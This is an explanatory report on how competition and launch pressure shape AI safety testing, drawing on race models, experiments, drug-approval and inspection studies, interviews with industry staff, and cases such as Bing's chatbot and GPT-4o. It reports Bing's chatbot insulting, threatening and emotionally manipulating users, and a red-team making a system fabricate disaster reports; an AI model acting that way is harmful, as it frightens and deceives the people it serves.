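However, adding teams reduces the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough. Weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Safety also improves when skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams then have little to gain by cutting precautions.

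In the two-firm game, firms rushed partly because outsiders bore the harm from failures. In this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the teams still race. However, the model has only one race and one winner, and no team can be sued, inspected or persuaded to cooperate. AI companies release new products every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the AI race as a series of rounds. A safe developer advances at normal speed and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

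If the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety checks and how likely a setback is. Suppose everybody cuts checks and the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly, but setbacks destroy part of it. Safe development is better for the group when the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

An individual developer does a different calculation. Two safe developers share the prize, as do two unsafe ones, but an unsafe developer with a safe rival takes it all. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, an unsafe developer's average share is three times as large as a safe one's, and it arrives 1.5 times as fast. Developers therefore end up choosing safety only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they end up being careless. If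 unsafe developers were twice as fast as safe ones, this range would be 50% to 83%.

Below the lower threshold, developers as a group earn more by rushing, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm there. They checked that their results hold when the racers share a setback, but this does not count harm to outsiders, such as the patients in the hospital whose computers were attacked. If the harm to outsiders is large, rules will be justified over a wider range.

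A company's incentive to develop safely also depends on how close the prize seems. In a long race, what a company earns along the way counts for more than a distant victory. Safe strategies then do better if setbacks are likely enough, or if unsafe developers are often caught and lose that round's earnings. The same penalty has little effect in a short race for a huge prize, because one round's earnings are trivial compared with the prize. If this carries over to AI, small fines will deter companies least when they believe a breakthrough is near, which is also when they are most tempted to rush.

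Later models differ on whether a big enough danger would stop the race. In the usual theory of investment, firms facing an expensive and irreversible mistake should wait and learn more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second can cancel this reason to wait. Holding back does not protect a company if its rival will launch anyway and a disaster caused by either firm would hurt it. In that model, companies race however large the catastrophe would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster allows endless racing but a high risk rules it out.

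Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* secrecy makes the race safer. The results probably differ because *Racing to the Precipice* models a single race, in which a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms make repeated decisions, and each will hold back only if it can see that the other is doing so too. AI companies are in a continuing relationship, so this model seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them expects a decisive win.

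### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs, each as a company.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

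A player who won the race could still lose all their earnings from it. The chance of this loss grew with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 61 points each at the lowest risk level, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. So in the riskier groups, both players do much better if both are safe. But a player who is unsafe once against a rival who is always safe wins the race with very little risk, and expects about 103 points in the 60% group.

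Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose the unsafe option, but found no clear link.

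The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group showed more unsafe behaviour, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

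In analyses that the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This looks like the copying in Han's earlier simulations, but some pairs may simply have contained two risk-takers. An analysis that allowed for differences between pairs gave a much smaller estimate, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

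The experiment gives weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe behaviour, than for the finding that people respond to each other. When both players had just been safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is only just significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. In a simpler version, the player who was ahead was slightly more likely to be unsafe.

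The experiment also can't show how much competition itself matters, because every participant had a rival and the same prize for winning. The stakes were a few pounds, nobody outside the race could be hurt, and the players were not executives who answer to engineers, lawyers and shareholders. A useful follow-up would give some players no rival, or vary the prize for coming first.

### When competition rewards care

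In theory, competition can also lead firms to do more checking, if buyers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety. In the two-firm game, a short check earns a firm 25 more than a full one. If customers paid a premium of more than 25 for a fully checked product, firms would do the full check even if the courts did nothing. Competition would then help customers, because a firm that refused to offer the safer product would lose them to one that did.

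Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt other people. When a product injures its own buyers, they can complain, leave and warn others, so the company risks losing sales as well as being sued. Buyers have much less reason to punish a company for harm to strangers. Trout expects frontier AI companies to have the weakest incentives to prevent rare catastrophes.

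An AI product can cause both kinds of harm. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and, if the supplier has rivals, can switch to one the same day. If the same assistant helps a stranger write malware, the customer may never find out. Stronger competition could therefore make the assistant more reliable for customers but leave the malware risk unchanged or even increase it.

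Competition also helps some parts of cultural fit more than others. Where users have money and a choice of products, it could well lead companies to improve dialect support, voices and local information. It will do less for a safeguard that matters to one user in ten thousand, particularly if neither the user nor the company recognises the failure. If customers could judge safety more easily, for instance by comparing published results, competition would encourage more of this work.

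### Deadlines in drug approval

Researchers can rarely vary a real company's competitors or launch dates, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The drug studies examine deadlines, so they can show whether people make worse decisions when time runs out, but not whether competition is the reason it runs out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Before 1992 it had no fixed time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patient groups and manufacturers complained that it was slow. Congress then let it collect fees from manufacturers in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on most priority drugs within six months and, from 1997, on most others within ten months. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

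In March 2008, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported that about 14% of drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were later withdrawn from the market or given the agency's most severe safety warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. One of the drugs approved just before a deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, objected in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

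The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter published a correction that July, acknowledging that his team had left out four or five severe warnings, but he said the FDA's records were wrong too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near a deadline was still three times as high, down from more than four times in the original figures. But these percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the result considerably.

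Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again over a longer period and with more measures of harm. They found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspected that the quality of review suffered most in the last stage, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

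They argue that an agency might let this happen because everybody can see a missed deadline, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. AI companies are tempted to cut late tests for much the same reason.

Differences between the drugs could also explain the pattern. Drugs with confusing evidence or unusual side effects take longer to review, which could push them close to the deadline, and they are more likely to cause trouble later whatever the schedule. Carpenter's team tried to compare similar drugs, but acknowledged the usual limits of studies without random assignment.

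Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made this objection in *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 study. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the reply included the agency's side. They argued that Carpenter's team had omitted obvious differences between the drugs and still had clear errors in their data. After they corrected the data and accounted for such differences, the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. This doesn't prove that deadlines are harmless, because a sample with few serious problems could easily miss a moderate effect. But the 15% and 5% figures shouldn't be read as the measured effect of rushing.

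The comparison with AI is useful mainly because the mechanism is similar. As a fixed launch date approaches, an AI tester also has to decide whether to speak up, repeat a test or accept a doubtful result. The tester has days or weeks, while the FDA had months, which could make the problem worse. The FDA could also refuse to approve a drug without losing sales, whereas an AI company loses sales when it delays its own product. However, an AI company can repair a product after release more easily than a drug company can change a pill, unless it has already let people download the model.

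### Races to publish and competing inspectors

Biology offers a closer comparison for studying rivalry itself. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database that includes objective measures of quality, so outsiders can check whether hurried structures are worse.

Scientists gain credit by publishing first. In another study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. The losing teams still received much of the credit, just as the second firm in the two-firm game still earned 40.

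In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before the work began. The more promising proteins attracted more competitors, and scientists finished mapping them faster but at lower quality. Important proteins might be harder to map, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures rather than to win credit for a few. In those groups, the link between a protein's importance and lower quality was weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about as strong. This is good evidence that competition itself lowered quality, though scientists were not randomly assigned to projects.

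The quality of protein structures fell even though specialists could measure it and the measurements were public. This suggests that publishing test results may not solve the problem on its own. The protein research is less useful for judging how much harm faulty AI could cause. A poor protein structure may mislead other researchers until somebody improves it, while a faulty chatbot can affect millions of people within days. AI companies also have customers and may face lawsuits, which could make them more careful than scientists competing for credit.

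The last case concerns the people who do the checking. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle exhaust tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers need a pass, and most of the pollution harms other people, so a driver with a dirty car may well prefer a lenient garage. The state limited what garages could charge, which left them fewer honest ways to compete.

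Inspection garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. This suggests that they passed more cars because drivers who can easily go elsewhere have more power over inspectors. The garages were in different places, so other local differences could explain part of the pattern, but the two findings support each other.

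Competition made checks worse here because the buyer of the check wanted a favourable result and outsiders were harmed if the check was bad. AI companies could come to have the same relationship with private evaluators. For now the resemblance is limited, because there are few capable evaluators, some are government bodies or nonprofits, and a developer cannot choose among thousands of them as a driver can choose a garage. Evaluators may still avoid being too critical because they depend on the developer for access. The comparison with garages would be much closer if AI companies hired and paid their own auditors, and an auditor that failed a model expected to lose the next contract to somebody else.

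## How does market pressure reach the people who do the checks?

Most people who test AI products work under a launch date, a budget, a manager who wants the product out this quarter, and a performance review that rewards some kinds of work and not others. Most testers never deal with a competitor, so if competition cuts safety checks, it does so largely through these pressures, which researchers can ask employees about.

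*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this kind from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, which includes many safety checks and some of the work of fitting a product to its users. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

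About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, only two included controlled experiments, and only nine had participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. The studies are good evidence of what employees experience, but they can't show how much testing the same companies would do without rivals.

### The launch date comes first

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees described companies where product managers controlled time and money, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. One said product teams were never hostile to her suggestions, but told her they had no time because they had to get to launch.

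Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model. They then had to rush to fix any serious problem the staff found before the deadline, if they could fix it at all. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because a plan is easier to change than a finished product.

A fixed date also shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to slow down. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention was asked to find evidence for slowing the product down. To convince the company, he would have had to show that it would lose more money by carrying on than by slowing down. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there, and when nobody could prove the harm, the product went ahead as planned.

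Later studies describe similar pressure. Deng and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which staff had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules and could check for bias only superficially. Leaders often resisted when employees asked for a delay. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another interview study, said that market competition, along with company incentives and project timelines, shapes the ethical limits of AI development.

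Late testing is common in China too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who do red-teaming there or work closely with it, at companies, universities and government projects. Red-teaming often took place just before a finished product was released, too late to influence the design. It could also be narrow. At a large social media company, one interviewee's team of four checked an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. They divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those.

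When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One said people who believe things easily, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Few had used research on real users to decide what to test. A team that works from a keyword list and doesn't know its users will probably miss threats that people express indirectly. But Ren and colleagues attribute such problems partly to companies' habit of doing what they have always done, so competition isn't always the reason for late testing.

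### Advice without authority

In late 2019, Rakova et al. (2020) interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Fourteen did this work alone, and eleven volunteered time outside their official jobs. Some organisations had not settled who was responsible, and one interviewee's colleagues responded with "Whose job is this?" when the interviewee raised fairness problems.

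Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or legal risk. Some employees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. At a workshop the researchers held afterwards, several groups proposed that employees, oversight committees and board members should be able to veto a system, and that nobody should be able to overrule the veto for other reasons.

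By the time of Ali and colleagues' study, more companies had created official posts, but the people in them still could not require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a product. At a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, a director who ran automated systems said he had never needed the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches.

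Ethics staff relied on persuasion. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible when a fault annoys customers but is likely to work less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

Some managers also turn against tests that succeed in exposing flaws. A red-teamer at an outside testing firm told Ren and colleagues that his team had made an AI system produce false reports of weather disasters. The leadership first thought the entertaining fakes might be useful for social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the people who defend the system. This is one man's account, but it shows why testers need managers who want to hear bad news.

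### What earns a promotion

Companies judge employees by figures such as revenue and monthly users. A team can cite a million new users from a launch in a performance review, but it can't count the accidents that a safety check prevented. Volunteers in the study by Rakova et al. struggled to explain their work in their reviews, and most interviewees had trouble showing what the work had achieved.

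Some engineers also want numerical targets for the checks themselves. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said engineers had asked what score a model needed on a fairness test, suggesting 80% or 85%. Such questions often have no legal or scientific answer. An engineer who has a target for revenue but none for fairness will find it easier to work on revenue.

Speaking up can also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to report a serious problem close to a launch, with nothing to protect him. Ali and colleagues found that such pressure often fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who were also among the most committed to the work. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made things worse by breaking up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended on.

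These accounts come from a self-selected group. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. People with the worst experiences may have been especially keen or especially afraid to talk, so it is hard to know which way this biases the results.

### Which users get tested

Staff shortages limit the breadth of testing as well as its speed. Deng and colleagues report that companies often assign engineers to building models first, which leaves few for fairness tests, and that they employ too few user researchers and policy staff. Computing power can also be scarce. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-head of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

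*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) gives the best account of how companies divide limited testing among different users. The researchers worked with 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held workshops to help the teams plan tests of whether a product worked equally well for different groups. Seven teams completed the workshops.

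Every team listed more groups than it could test at once. When choosing between them, team members considered how serious the harm might be, but they mostly had to guess because many teams never spoke to those affected. They also favoured groups for which they already had data, groups whose complaints might spread on social media, and problems they could fix quickly. One team member gave British English as an example of an easy fix, although its speakers are unlikely to be the people the product serves worst.

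Customers could also decide what counted as success. One team was building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. If the detector was too strict, it would block innocent people's payments, and if it was too lenient, it would let fraud through. The team let the companies choose how to measure its performance, and the people whose payments it might block were not involved in the discussion.

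Almost every team said its company ranked markets in tiers. One manager explained that language products often started with English in the United States and Canada, then moved through languages in tiers 1, 2 and 3, mostly based on business opportunity. The manager worried that speakers of a tier 3 language might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind at work.

Speakers of lower-tier languages can also get a product too early. Many teams felt pressure to enter new markets before checking whether the product worked fairly there, and releases did not seem to depend on such checks. "We're doing it all at once," said a manager whose team was under pressure to release more products faster. Another admitted having no expertise in most of the languages the product supported. When companies rank languages by market value, a community may therefore wait years for a product and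 then get one that nobody has tested with its members.

These rankings are strong evidence that money affects cultural work, but weaker evidence that competition does, because a company with no rivals would probably also start with its richest customers. Competition is more likely to explain the hurry to enter the next market, though a company may hurry simply because it wants to grow.

### What more time would not fix

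Complaints about lack of knowledge are about as common as complaints about low priority. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even staff officially responsible for this work often lacked the training to do it well. More time would not have done much to help some of them, who ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding any of them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

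Companies may also not have agreed on what they are testing for. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews with practitioners in 23 countries, concludes that they need to agree on definitions of fairness that suit each project, ways to measure it and formal procedures. Privacy rules also kept some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied from comparing groups of users, because the teams could not collect data on who belonged to which group.

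A lack of money can matter more than competition. According to several studies in the review, start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible-AI work because they are trying to survive and have no specialist team. Competition makes their survival less certain, but a start-up with little money would be short of testers even without competitors.

Fairness testing has also become more established. Before 2023 many employees had never tested a model for fairness, and those who did often acted on their own initiative. Since then Deng and colleagues have found more specialist jobs, routine tests and oversight boards, and at some companies good records of testing now count in employees' performance reviews. This happened while competition over chatbots was growing, so competition can't simply have displaced this work. Regulation and customer demands pushed companies to do more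 of it. But employees still report that responsible-AI teams are far smaller than the teams building the models.

### A comparison of four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) tries to connect these problems directly to competition. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe a company whose ethical oversight is real but has little influence on decisions. A company with sincere principles and capable reviewers could still have this problem. It differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look good.

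Frimpong proposes five ways in which this happens:

- Reviewers can't take a concern to somebody with the power to change or delay a product.
- Faster development leaves less time for review.
- Leaders put speed and market position ahead of ethical concerns.
- Several departments share responsibility, so nobody clearly has it.
- The company's public commitments give its ethics staff visibility but no power.

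He looked for these in public documents and news reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He points to the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google, which he describes as dismissals, and to the spread of oversight there across engineering, legal, policy, product and research departments. He also cites the resignations of safety researchers at OpenAI and its 2023 leadership crisis, during rapid commercial growth. He argues that Meta tended to respond to problems after releasing its systems rather than intervene during development. Microsoft had formal standards and reviews before the boom in generative AI, and he found less visible conflict there.

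The five mechanisms fit what employees say in interviews, and they make a useful checklist for examining a company. Frimpong's comparison is much weaker as evidence that competition causes them, because he chose only companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies. To see what competition changes, he also needed to study companies that faced little of it, or the same company before and after a rival's launch. He acknowledges that he worked alone, so nobody checked his coding of the documents, and that he had no interviews or internal records.

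The dates are also a problem, because Gebru and Mitchell left Google in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT started the present race in late 2022. Some of the evidence on Meta concerns even older disputes over content moderation. Frimpong found less conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as a sign that mature oversight can weaken under pressure. Less conflict could equally mean that Microsoft's oversight worked, or that its disputes stayed private.

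### When rivals appear in the rules

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none of the companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, or racing, as a risk, though experts in the team's earlier survey had rated it among the most severe. However, most of these companies don't build the most advanced models, and the sample left out developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers chose the sample in December 2025.

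*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worried early on that the last stage of developing human-level AI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company handled catastrophic risks, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

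The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get the same help from another. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the conditions applied, at a time when it was losing customers to the rival. The clause could also let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards, especially if other companies adopted similar rules. In the two-firm game, such a rule would allow both firms to shorten their checks.

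In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause the development of more dangerous models if it could not make them safe enough, even if nobody else paused. It argued that if careful developers stopped while their competitors continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument is strong when rivals already have equally capable models, because a pause then prevents little harm, but weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because its pause would delay the danger itself. A unilateral promise also matters most when rivals refuse to stop, and that is when Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound.

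These two changes are more direct evidence than most of the interviews because they show companies taking rivals into account in their own rules. They don't show that either company has cut a particular test as a result.

### What employees feared in November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

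OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's statement that it may slow down is weaker than the promise it gave up in February, because it leaves the decision to the executives.

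Mills had more than two dozen sources, so the worries were probably not limited to a few unhappy people. But the sources spoke anonymously, and there is no count of the employees who disagreed with them. They also described a fear about future decisions, not a case in which executives had released a model over their objections. At the time, the models that worried them most were unreleased, and both companies were struggling to make them safe enough.

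## What happened when AI products were released in a hurry?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model despite doubts from some of its own testers, and it later explained the decision in unusual detail. Three other launches have drawn similar criticism: Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. In some of these cases, the company fairly clearly cut or overruled a safety check, but it is usually much less clear that doing so caused the harm or that the company hurried because of a rival.

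### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2022–2023

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had trailed far behind Google for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on February 6, 2023, and the next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced a new Bing with a chatbot. O'Brien (2023), covering the launch for the Associated Press, wrote that it could give Microsoft a head start over other technology companies. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

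Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon began to insult and frighten people. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he was unhappily married. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited how many messages a user could exchange with the chatbot. After that, Bing politely ended the conversation when users asked about its feelings. Business Today (2023) reported that Microsoft worked for several months before people could again have long conversations without such outbursts, and that the chatbot still often gave wrong answers.

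Microsoft had received a warning about its chatbot Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, who had been using Sydney in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot's behaviour, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." Mollman could not confirm that the messages were real, but they closely resemble what Roose and others saw three months later.

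According to Semafor, another user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. The customer service agent who answered on the forum did not seem to know what the chatbot was. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of search, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

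Microsoft's executives argued that they could only have found such faults in public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes an interview in which Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, made the same argument. They may well be right about the lab, but Microsoft had also tested a chatbot outside it, in India, and that test seems to have found the fault. Microsoft had nobody who both read the complaints and could act on them before the launch.

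Microsoft did check the product in other ways. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy staff had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Microsoft also gave the new Bing to a limited number of users first. This probably kept the damage small, and the main harms were distress and embarrassment.

### Did Microsoft skip the safety board?

A more serious accusation is that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the accusation to The New York Times in 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new version contained GPT-4,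 which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo added that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft denied his account. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

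Two later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell his board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that in May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it.

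Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but objected that companies need to get used to following their safety procedures before models become more dangerous. That is a good reason to care about the test even if it harmed nobody. The case is still limited evidence, because a review might have approved the model anyway.

Microsoft says it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020. It may therefore have used more than one system there, and it is unclear from Gupta's post which one produced the insults. If it was an older model, the complaint was still a warning about Microsoft's chatbots, but the insults did not result from skipping the review of GPT-4.

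Gupta complained a week before ChatGPT appeared, so excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain a test that was already under way. The much older rivalry with Google could. In court documents that GeekWire examined, Scott wrote in 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models, a concern that helped persuade Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. The same documents describe financial pressure on OpenAI in 2022, when Altman told employees that they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. None of this evidence shows why anybody would have skipped the safety board.

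The evidence about the February launch is better. Citing internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, The New York Times reported that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines. Communications Today, which carried the report, also quotes an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things the company could fix later. Schillace wrote this about a month after the Bing launch, so it shows the mood at Microsoft rather than the reason for the launch date.

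Google was reacting too. In January 2023 it had created a fast track called the "Green Lane" to get its ethics reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. Business Today also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in giving that warning, because the new Bing competed with ChatGPT for attention.

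### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI itself confirmed that it had tested GPT-4o in a hurry. The model was its first big chance to run the tests for catastrophic risks in its new Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three anonymous insiders. One of them said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began and that "we basically failed at the process."

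A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week had been enough to finish them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, but said it would allow more time in future. Fortune (2024), also citing people familiar with the matter, later reported that the testing period was nine days.

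The preparedness team had tried to reduce the risks of the short testing week. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisory group to expect little time to review the results.

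The fallback plan was sensible. If a bad result means missing the launch date, everybody has a reason to hope for a good one, and having another version ready reduces this pressure. But the plan could only help with dangers that the testers found and the advisers understood within the week.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a much longer period of outside testing, from early March to late June 2024. It says that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to versions of the model during that time. Ten people tested early checkpoints, 30 tested checkpoints with some safeguards, and then 65 tested later versions. In the last phase, 65 tried the near-final voice feature in the iPhone app.

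The two accounts describe different work. The Post wrote about tests for catastrophic risks, which the team planned to start "the moment we have the model". The red-teaming covered many other dangers, including erotic content, fraud and bias, and much of it used unfinished versions. So it is misleading to say that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week, but the long red-teaming is not evidence against the complaint about the catastrophic-risk tests.

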